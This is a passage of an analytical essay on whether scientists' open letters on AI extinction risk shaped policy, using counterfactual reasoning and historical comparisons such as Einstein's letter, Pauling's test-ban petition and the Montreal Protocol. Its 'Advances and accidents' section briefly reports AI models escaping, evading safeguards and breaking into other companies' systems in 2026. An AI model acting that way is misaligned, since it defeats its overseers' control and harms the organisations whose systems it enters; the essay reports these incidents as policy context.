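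The second test, which Fearon calls "cotenability", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is probably the one people fail most often. Some historians blame the First World War on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that whoever attacked first would win. Scott Sagan replied that leaders who believed in defence would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. A historian therefore can't remove the belief and assume that everything else in 1914 would have stayed the same.

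Scholars disagree about whether the imagined change has to be possible. Jon Elster thought it illegitimate to imagine away something that had to happen according to our own theories. Fearon replies that an inevitable event can still be a cause, and that critics should instead show what else would have changed. He expects small changes, such as a single decision, to pass this test more easily than large ones, such as the absence of nationalism.

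He also discusses Pascal's remark that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Even if that is true, her nose seems a poor explanation of the First World War. One solution is to count something as a cause only if it made the actual outcome more likely than the many others that could have followed. The same problem arises in AI policy. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI in it. The film may have affected Biden's mood, but it did little to make his executive order more likely than any other response.

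The extinction statement has a milder form of this weakness, because it proposes no policy. It could help explain why a government acted on extreme risk, but not why Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### A May without the statement

Applying these rules to "no statement in May 2023" means choosing what to remove. The smallest change removes only the statement itself. For example, one of the company heads might have hesitated, leading the Center for AI Safety to postpone the release and never publish it. That could easily have happened to a small nonprofit, and it would have left nearly everything else in place. GPT-4 and the pause letter would already have come out, Sam Altman would already have testified to the Senate, and Geoffrey Hinton would already have left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

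In this version, the most certain change is that Rishi Sunak doesn't have the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to use, and Ursula von der Leyen doesn't have the statement to quote. Their decisions seem less likely to change, because the British government was already discussing existential threats with the companies, and the European Parliament's committees had already approved their rules for foundation models. The people who had agreed to sign would also have found other ways to say the same thing, and many of them had another chance in October, when the first version of the *Science* paper appeared. I would estimate that the statement's own effect on those decisions was low but not zero, because a hesitant official might have needed that exact sentence that week.

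Removing the scientists' whole public campaign is a much larger change. There would have been no pause letter, Hinton would have stayed quietly at Google, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell would not have testified to the Senate in July 2023. The investigator then has to explain why the scientists stayed silent. If GPT-4 had been too weak to worry them, it would also have worried senators less. If they had judged the risk to be low, the investigator has to explain why the company heads, who had talked about such dangers for years, judged it differently.

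The most defensible counterfactual is one in which the scientists were just as worried but spoke only in journals and private meetings. Demis Hassabis would still have briefed Sunak, but the warnings would have lacked public support from famous people with no AI company to promote, and company heads would have become the main voices on extreme risk. Sceptics could then have dismissed the subject as marketing much more easily. This is the most plausible way in which the scientists were hard to replace. The same policies might have happened without the one-sentence statement but not without the wider campaign, though nobody can say with much confidence which policies would have failed without the scientists.

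### Replacements, channels and sources

A rival cause can produce the policy without the statement. It can also be a channel for the statement's influence, for example if the statement changed public opinion, which then changed the policy. Or it can be a common source that prompted both the statement and the policy.

Analysts can underestimate a letter's effect if they control for something the letter changed. Suppose a letter raises the share of worried voters from 40% to 50% in the countries where newspapers cover it, and this raises the chance of parliamentary hearings from 20% to 30%. An analyst who compares only countries with equally worried voters will find no difference and conclude that the letter did nothing, although its whole effect came from worrying more voters. Analysts can also overestimate the effect if they fail to control for something that led to both the letter and the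 hearings. If GPT-4 prompted both, for example, they may credit the letter with hearings that GPT-4 caused.

### Advances and accidents

Visible advances in AI are the strongest rival cause, especially for the timing of government action. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. It was introduced days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier, in May 2023, so the escape explains the bill's timing far better than his signature does. The escape doesn't explain why Lieu wrote the bill when most of his colleagues didn't, but his long-standing concern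 might.

Two months later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and work towards an international institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) first mentions AI systems that had evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, before adding that "leading scientists and executives" are warning about the pace of development. The order of two paragraphs is weak evidence of motive, but the leaders clearly thought the accidents made a good opening argument.

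In 2023, advances in AI were mainly a source of the scientists' statements, since they alarmed scientists as well as politicians. Without the statements, the advances could have had only part of the same effect on policy. A politician who sees a chatbot write an essay may worry about cheating or jobs, but someone has to connect the technology to extinction. By 2026, when models were breaking into other companies' computers, politicians needed less help to see that controlling AI was a problem.

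### Executives and advocacy groups

Company executives are an unusual rival cause because some of them also signed the extinction statement. The best evidence that they had separate influence is that Altman asked the Senate for licensing two weeks before the statement came out. They also had direct access to governments. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called for common testing standards. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026) credits Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive with proposing on-site inspectors.

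So executives could have asked for rules even without the statement. The statement also worked through them, since their names made it newsworthy. But their requests have changed with the politics. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, told the Senate in 2025 that requiring approval before a model's release would be disastrous, and supported inspectors in 2026. The extinction statement stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain these changes. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, argues in an extract from the AI Now Institute that public fear has made it untenable for executives to oppose all regulation, so each tries to get into "the driver's seat". If she is right, their requests are partly an effect of public opinion.

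Executives' support isn't enough to produce a policy either. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) notes that President Trump's resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk.

Funded advocacy groups organised three of the four statements. The Future of Life Institute organised two, and the Center for AI Safety organised one. The groups also had other ways to reach officials. For example, Open Philanthropy, which supported the Center for AI Safety, also paid for a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices. If a fellow persuaded a senator in the same month the senator read the extinction statement, someone relying on a simple comparison would mistake the fellow's influence for the statement's.

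Advocates also reuse the scientists' authority. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a declaration of AI principles by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by online video creators, invites people to join "a chorus of experts" in calling for a global slowdown. The Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Advocacy is therefore also a channel between scientists and policymakers, since experts' warnings help recruit the public and the groups take the public's names to legislators. For a donor, the useful counterfactual is what the same money would have achieved without a letter, which nobody seems to have estimated.

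### Voters and rival states

Pew Research Center surveys found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4's release, the pause letter and the extinction statement all fell within or close to those eight months. The letter and the statement could have influenced policy by raising public concern, but concern could equally have risen and influenced policy without them, because millions of people were trying the technology for themselves.

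Polls that campaigners commission are harder to use. The Future of Life Institute published one together with its superintelligence statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark claimed, based on the last figure, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% may include people with no opinion, and those who reject the status quo may want many different things. Because the poll and the statement came out together, a politician impressed by them could have been responding to either.

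Competition between states is the rival cause least influenced by the scientists. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and months before any of the four statements. In the autumn of 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within a week of each other, and Biden signed his executive order two days before Sunak's summit opened. Governments that wanted to lead on AI rules had a good reason to take these steps in 2023 whatever the scientists said.

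Competition can also prevent a policy. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and reports his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some people in the industry object to any mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A statement might therefore have increased support for a ban while fear of China cancelled the effect. Anyone who saw only that no ban passed would conclude that the statement had done nothing.

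### When the statement stands and the policy doesn't

The pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but AI companies did not pause. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) observed that they had sped up over the next six months, and compared the supposed pause to a "firing gun". Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter may even have done its cause some harm. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote it had undermined their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

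Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The president had changed, but the scientists had not withdrawn their statements, and AI had become more capable. The American AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

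The superintelligence statement has a thinner record, partly because it is newer. By early December 2026, just over 13 months after its release, no government had adopted the prohibition it calls for. The closest match is a bill in the US Congress, and the evidence about the bill's origins is mixed.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. A draft of the bill on Sanders's website (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the pause letter and the superintelligence statement just before the clause that imposes the moratorium, but the signatories had not asked for a halt to construction. The press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), cites the pause letter together with remarks by Musk, Hassabis and Amodei about slowing down.

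In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, as the signatories of the superintelligence statement want, but it goes further. The signatories want a ban that ends once there is scientific consensus and public support. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a ban with no such condition, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also cover systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, whereas the statement's organisers defined superintelligence as outperforming all humans at most of them.

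This time the sponsors didn't mention the scientists' statement when they announced their bill on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the summer's accidents and the companies' own promises to stop if their systems became unsafe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. The statement may still have influenced the bill, since the March draft shows that Sanders's office knew its exact words more than five months earlier. This is uncertain because other people had also demanded a ban, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in a book published a month before the statement. The bill had no number when it was announced, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

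These cases show that a statement by eminent scientists is not enough to produce a policy, but the statements could still have mattered, because a cause can raise the chance of something that never happens. For example, suppose three hypotheses about the pause letter start out equally likely: it gave a pause a 50% chance, it raised the chance from 0.1% to 1%, or it left the chance at 0.1%. After no pause occurs, the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 33% to 20%, and the other two rise to about 40% each. The lack of a pause is therefore decent evidence that the letter didn't have a large effect, but it barely helps us tell whether the effect was small or zero.

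Trump's revocation of Biden's order in 2025 is even less informative about the order's origins. The order could stay in force only while the president wanted it, but that doesn't tell us whether the scientists were needed to produce it in 2023. Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of a California AI bill that several scientists had supported is similarly uninformative about that bill's origins.

The American chip controls and the EU Council's December 2022 position on the AI Act, which covered general-purpose AI, show that governments could act on advanced AI without any of these four texts. It doesn't follow that they would have taken every later step without them.

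### Did the statements make the subject respectable?

Defenders of the statements often reply that counting laws is the wrong way to measure their effect. In their view, the statements made it respectable to discuss extreme AI risk, and the policies came later through people who then felt able to speak. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* aimed from the beginning to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. Six months after the pause letter, Axios judged that it had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears".

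The claim is plausible, but to make it testable its defenders need to say whose behaviour changed, and roughly when.

They also need to check whether worried people became more willing to speak or more people became worried. A statement that makes the subject respectable should have the first effect, and a frightening new AI model should have the second. Suppose that 40 of 100 officials are privately worried about extinction and 5 of them have said so in public. If a year later 40 are still worried but 20 have said so, the share of worried officials who have spoken has risen from one in eight to one in two, as we would expect if the statement had made the subject respectable. If instead 80 are worried and 10 have said so, the number who have spoken has doubled but the share is still one in eight. That would count against the claim that the statement made officials more willing to speak, even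 though a search of speeches would show a sharp rise in warnings.

Measuring private worry requires emails, diaries or confidential surveys from before the statement, because officials may later remember having been worried all along. The ridicule they risked by speaking is easier to study. Researchers could record how often journalists or opponents mocked politicians who raised extinction, before and after May 2023. If the rate of mockery stayed the same while the number of warnings rose, the subject had become more urgent without becoming more respectable. The claim would also be weaker if nearly all the officials who spoke up had done so before, or if the change began before the statements came out.

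Some of the evidence limits the claim. Downing Street publicly mentioned "existential threats" six days before the extinction statement, so that statement wasn't what first made the phrase acceptable there, though the pause letter might have helped. In Washington, any new respectability didn't last. In February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. By September 2026, potential presidential candidates were competing to publish plans for regulating AI, according to Fortune. The statements were public the whole time, so on their own they can't explain either the decline or the recovery. A defender of the claim could still argue that politicians responded so quickly to the accidents of 2026 because scientists had given them the words three years earlier.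 One test would be whether legislators who had engaged with the scientists' warnings first described the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control over AI, while the others described it as ordinary hacking.

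## Experiments and historical cases where influence could be checked

Researchers have sometimes given expert information to randomly chosen officials and withheld it from others. The two groups should differ, on average, only in what the researchers told them, so the uninformed group shows what the informed officials would have done without the information. In a few older cases, historians can read the private papers of the officials who made the decisions, which is mostly still impossible for AI policy.

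### Mayors in Brazil

In late 2016 Brazil's national confederation of municipalities held a training convention for mayors about to start a new term. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues took 1,818 of these mayors and invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor showed what such letters look like and how much they had raised tax payments in earlier trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

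About 32% of the uninvited municipalities adopted the policy. Attending the session raised adoption by about 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they tended to be younger and better educated. The researchers therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, then adjusted for how many came, because comparing attendees with non-attendees would have been misleading. The invitation itself must have raised adoption by only about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3).

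The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. But the mayors' and tax officials' answers gave similar estimates, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

We can use these figures to calculate the probability of necessity. Suppose that the mayors who attended would otherwise have used the letters at the same rate as the uninvited group, and that the session deterred none of them from using the letters. Then about 42% of those who attended used the letters, and the chance that one of these users needed the session to do so is 10.3/42, or about one in four. So even where expert information worked, most of the officials who heard it and then did what it recommended would have done so anyway.

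Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment with 764 municipal officials, who estimated the effect of an early childhood programme before and after seeing a real study's result. On average the officials moved towards the result, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates. They gave larger studies more weight, but the difference was much smaller than Bayes' rule would suggest. The researchers roughly calculated that, relative to what they already believed, officials should have given a large Colombian study 10.9 times as much weight as a small Jamaican one, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. If officials treat signatures the same way, 30,000 signatures may persuade them little more than 300.

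The experiment doesn't show what persuaded the mayors. They may have responded to the research, or may simply have learned that reminder letters existed. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. They had also chosen a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial, unlike a law that restricts some of the world's richest companies.

### Emails to American legislators

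The other experiment was about AI, but it measured a much weaker outcome. For *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some legislators got expert information with a fact sheet, some got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others got only background on the think tank. The messages also varied in whether they emphasised ethics or economic and technological competition.

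The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, or registered for or attended a webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background message and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information. The ethical and economic messages also did about equally well. Legislators in states with no AI laws and those in well-staffed legislatures engaged more than others.

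These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 5% of offices had responded to the background message, a 28% increase would bring that to 6.4%. A click is also weak evidence of influence on a vote, and in many offices an assistant probably did the clicking.

Adam Zelizer ran an experiment closer to lawmaking. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that he briefed state legislators on pending bills, and that the briefings made them more likely to cosponsor the bills. Their office mates also changed their behaviour without being briefed, so asking officials whether they read a letter will miss some of its effect.

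### Is a statement like a briefing?

The experiments make it more believable that officials listen to experts at all. They are much weaker evidence of how much a signed public statement influences governments, because a statement works differently from a briefing.

The Brazilian mayors learned about one measure they could adopt on their own authority, at a session organised by a confederation they already trusted. The extinction statement contains no measure to adopt, and officials would usually have needed a legislature's agreement to carry out the measures in the *Science* paper.

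A public statement can also influence policy through the press, voters and slow changes in how people think. Hjort and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out these indirect routes, so a statement's full effect could be larger or smaller than the 10-point effect they found.

Once a statement is in every newspaper, no uninformed group is left for comparison, but organisers could run a smaller test just before publication. They could email the text to all state legislators, include the signatories' names in a random half of the emails, and count how many legislators from each half asked for a meeting. This would measure the effect of adding the names when legislators read the statement privately, but it would not measure the effect of the headlines.

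### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Many people regard this letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum says there is "no doubt" that the letter was "vital".

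The letter was private and had one famous signatory, so it isn't a consensus statement. But Roosevelt, who made the decision, acknowledged it in writing, which is the kind of evidence investigators of AI policy would love to find. Alexander Sachs, his friend and unofficial adviser, presented the letter to him on 11 October. Eight days later Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, thanked Einstein and said he had found the material so important that "I have convened a Board" to investigate it. This is close to a smoking gun for the claim that the letter led to a committee.

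The committee did very little. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account, records that the committee received its first money, $6,000, by February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single wartime laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars. The project that eventually built the bomb cost about $2 billion.

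The government had received a warning before the letter. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet Navy officials, who asked the scientists to keep them informed.

A British report had a much larger effect. In 1940 Britain set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to study whether an atomic bomb was possible. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, as the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but not to start production without further permission.

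The committee that Einstein's letter had produced was of little help. According to the Nuclear Museum, the British physicist Mark Oliphant discovered that its chairman, Lyman Briggs, had locked the British reports in his safe without showing them to the members. Oliphant then went to other American scientists, and his message eventually reached Bush. But Oliphant may not have been essential, because Bush had already received a draft of the report in July from the American liaison office in London.

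Even without the MAUD report, another report might have had the same effect. In November 1941 an American committee that had not seen the MAUD report reached broadly the same conclusion, though it was less optimistic. That looks like the shelved second letter in the earlier example of pre-emption. But Bush had set the committee's questions partly to check the British findings, so without the MAUD report the American one might have been different or later.

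In 2014, Grace asked Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about the letter (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). He doubted that the bomb's timetable would have changed much without it. Sachs was already steering Roosevelt towards the subject, and Wellerstein suspected that another part of the government, such as the Navy's research laboratory, would soon have set up a similar committee. He called this speculative, and said the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. He thought serious historians would not find his account very controversial, although he put it more strongly than most. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* gives the letter somewhat more credit, and treats Roosevelt's response as the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project.

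The two documents differed in much more than their authors' fame. A government-appointed committee wrote the MAUD report, which gave a quantity, a method and a date to an administrator who could act on them. This made it more like the International AI Safety Report than an open letter, but the MAUD report also recommended a course of action, which the Safety Report is not allowed to do.

### Pauling's petition and the test ban

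Linus Pauling's campaign against nuclear testing is a closer match for the AI statements. In May 1957 Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, drafted an appeal for a treaty to end the tests. Abrams (2000), in *Linus Pauling*, reports that two thousand American scientists signed it within two weeks. In January 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition signed by 9,235 scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine, and the total later passed 11,000. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

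Pauling learned that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize on the day the treaty took effect. At the ceremony Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the prize committee, asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about by then if no responsible scientist had kept warning governments and the public about the tests. This counterfactual is much larger than removing Pauling's petition, because it also removes years of speeches, books and letters. Jahn also had a motive to credit the warnings, because he had to justify the prize. Abrams reports that he had struggled to persuade his own committee to choose Pauling.

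Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified American documents to describe how the three governments reached the treaty. Their account doesn't mention Pauling. It shows that officials cared a great deal about world opinion, which Pauling was trying to change, but they had started worrying about it before he wrote his appeal. In 1954, fallout from an American test hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. That May, President Eisenhower complained to his advisers that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

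The fallout data are both a rival explanation to Pauling's petition and part of his influence. *From Activism to Apathy* describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. This contamination would have frightened people without any petition. But people couldn't detect strontium-90 themselves, so someone had to measure it and explain what it does to bones, and Pauling was among the scientists who explained it.

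Eisenhower's recorded reaction to the 1957 appeal was irritation at scientists who seemed "to be out of their own field of competence". He was more willing to listen to scientists chosen by governments. In the summer of 1958, an official conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. The next day, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the other two powers did. The experts' conclusion was not the only cause, since the Soviet Union had already put pressure on him by halting its own tests in March.

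The petition is a poor explanation for the date of the treaty. In 1961 the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing, and in two years they set off more than 200 weapons, although thousands of scientists had publicly asked them not to. The petition was the same in 1963, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both sides keener on an agreement. They still couldn't agree on inspections to check for underground tests, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused a partial ban until late spring 1963. Secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by President Kennedy in June then helped produce a treaty that didn't cover underground tests. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would help stop other countries, above all China, from getting the bomb.

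In late 1961, Pauling sent Khrushchev a draft treaty that Abrams calls "strikingly similar" to the final one. But Burr and Montford note that the United States had already suggested a ban limited to the same three environments in 1959, so the resemblance doesn't show that the negotiators took anything from Pauling.

Some historians give much more credit to people outside government. Wittner argues in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* that the mass campaign for disarmament produced the treaty. He quotes Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", and Secretary of State Dulles warning that the political losses from testing would exceed the small military gains. He also credits Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of an anti-nuclear group, who carried messages between Kennedy and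 Khrushchev and helped write the June speech. Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, instead emphasises elite physicists who used their influence inside government to press for arms control.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Wittner's evidence is strongest on why both presidents wanted to be seen to stop testing, while Burr and Montford's is strongest on why the agreement came in 1963 and covered only some tests. The most defensible claim for Pauling is that he contributed to the agreement by helping to turn fallout into a political problem. Governments might have ignored that problem in quieter times, but after the missile crisis they found a partial solution. None of these accounts identifies a decision that the petition itself changed.

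### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, governments agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In the popular account of these events, scientists agreed on the danger and governments followed their advice.

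Peter Haas gave a more careful version of this in a 1992 article on the CFC ban. He credited an epistemic community, the kind of expert network described earlier, of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared their concern. In his account, they drew attention to the threat, kept governments informed and pushed for cuts. His best evidence is that the United States, where the network had good access to government, pressed for deep cuts, while Britain and France, where it had much less access, resisted for longer.

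The comparison is suggestive, but the countries also differed in their commercial interests. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American manufacturers feared further rules that would bind only them, so they had a reason to accept international limits. European manufacturers had valuable exports to protect.

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin agreed that science mattered but denied that scientific consensus had produced the treaty. Scientists still disagreed about a good deal in 1987, and most avoided recommending policies. She gave more weight to "knowledge brokers", many of them staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who chose how to present the science. Models at the time predicted fairly small ozone losses if emissions stayed level, which made a freeze look sufficient. The brokers instead emphasised the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere,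 which only very deep cuts would stop.

The dates support Litfin on one important point, because the measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs became public only after the negotiators had signed. They had agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet established its cause. Litfin thought it influenced them anyway, by making caution seem reasonable. The 50% cut also came from a bargain between the Americans, who wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, and the Europeans, who preferred something closer to a cap, not from a scientific model. Scientific agreement better explains the 1990 decision to phase out the main CFCs completely, because by then negotiators had the evidence.

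The dispute is partly about how to classify people. Haas counts an Environmental Protection Agency official who pressed for deep cuts as a member of the epistemic community, while Litfin counts the same official as a broker of other people's knowledge. To decide between these accounts, we would need to know whether such officials came to favour deep cuts because of the science or chose the science that suited cuts they already favoured.

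In a later history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gave much of the credit to official scientific assessments, which limited what negotiators could plausibly dispute. The assessments made some excuses for inaction harder to use, but they didn't dictate a policy. Parson's view is probably the most useful one for thinking about AI. The dates contradict the popular account that governments simply followed a scientific consensus.

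### Genuine evidence that misled

Roosevelt did write to Einstein, and Pauling's draft did resemble the final treaty, but people mistakenly used such evidence to support a larger claim than it justified.

Likelihood ratios make the mistake easier to see. Roosevelt would almost certainly not have written that letter if Einstein's had played no part in the creation of the committee, so the ratio is very high for the claim that it did play a part. But he would have written it in October 1939 whether or not the committee went on to matter for the bomb, so the ratio is close to 1 for the claim that Einstein started the Manhattan Project. Similarly, a private note in which Rishi Sunak thanked a signatory for prompting the Bletchley summit would be strong evidence that the signatory influenced the summit, but nearly worthless as evidence about anything the British government did two years later.

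Matching content misled because people compared the treaty with Pauling's draft and not with the earlier American proposals.

Routine records were more reliable. Budgets showed that the uranium committee was a minor project, and dated memos showed who had seen the British report and when. Similarly, an AI safety institute's annual staffing and spending would show more about a government's commitment than the speech announcing the institute.

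### Why famous cases are a biased sample

People remember Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt because the United States built the bomb. Scientists' appeals in 1945 are much less famous, although the scientists were at least as eminent as in 1939 and far better informed. That spring, Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again because Szilard wanted to discuss the long-term consequences of nuclear weapons. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* recounts that Roosevelt died before they could meet, and that President Truman referred Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. In June Szilard helped write the Franck Report, which warned of a nuclear arms race. The United States dropped the bombs in August.

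*Containing science*, a dissertation on American scientists who opposed nuclear weapons, covers the whole Cold War and describes their "consistent defeat". The government questioned some scientists' loyalty, promoted experts who disagreed with them and sometimes adopted their arguments for its own purposes. The test ban treaty was a partial exception. It succeeded for people who wanted milk free of fallout, but it was mostly a failure for people who wanted disarmament, because it made underground testing routine and relieved the public pressure.

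Suppose that scientists publish 200 appeals. Governments later do what 20 of them asked for, and in 5 of those cases they would not have done it without the appeal. Someone who studies only the 20 apparent successes will conclude that appeals work a quarter of the time. The true figure is 2.5%. (These numbers are invented, since nobody seems to have compiled the full list.)

Someone who looks only at famous letters can also miss cases where scientists had influence. In 1939 Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Few people have heard of this, but Wellerstein thinks it was Szilard's most important achievement. The agreement failed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot published anyway, but in Wellerstein's account it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. That practice grew into the secrecy system of the Manhattan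 Project, and parts of that system lasted long after the war.

Researchers would get a better sample by listing every appeal that met a fixed standard, such as 100 signatures from working scientists, before checking what governments did. For AI, they would track both the pause letter and the letters that got no press coverage.

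## A worked case: California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

Until researchers have such a list, they can study single cases closely, and California's frontier AI bills have enough public records to make this possible. Before each vote, committee staff publish an analysis of the bill with footnotes, lists of supporters and reasons for the latest amendments. State Senator Scott Wiener got two of these bills through the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, Senate Bill 53, a year later.

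### The veto and the second attempt

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have banned developers from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Prominent scientists then took opposite sides. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt academic research and open-source AI.

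The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from that September, reproduces much of Newsom's veto message. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the vetoed bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

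Newsom asked Li to lead a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. In its announcement that day, the office of the Governor of California (2025) described the group's task in almost the same words as the veto message.

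Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added the duties that now make up most of the law. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

### How the citations changed

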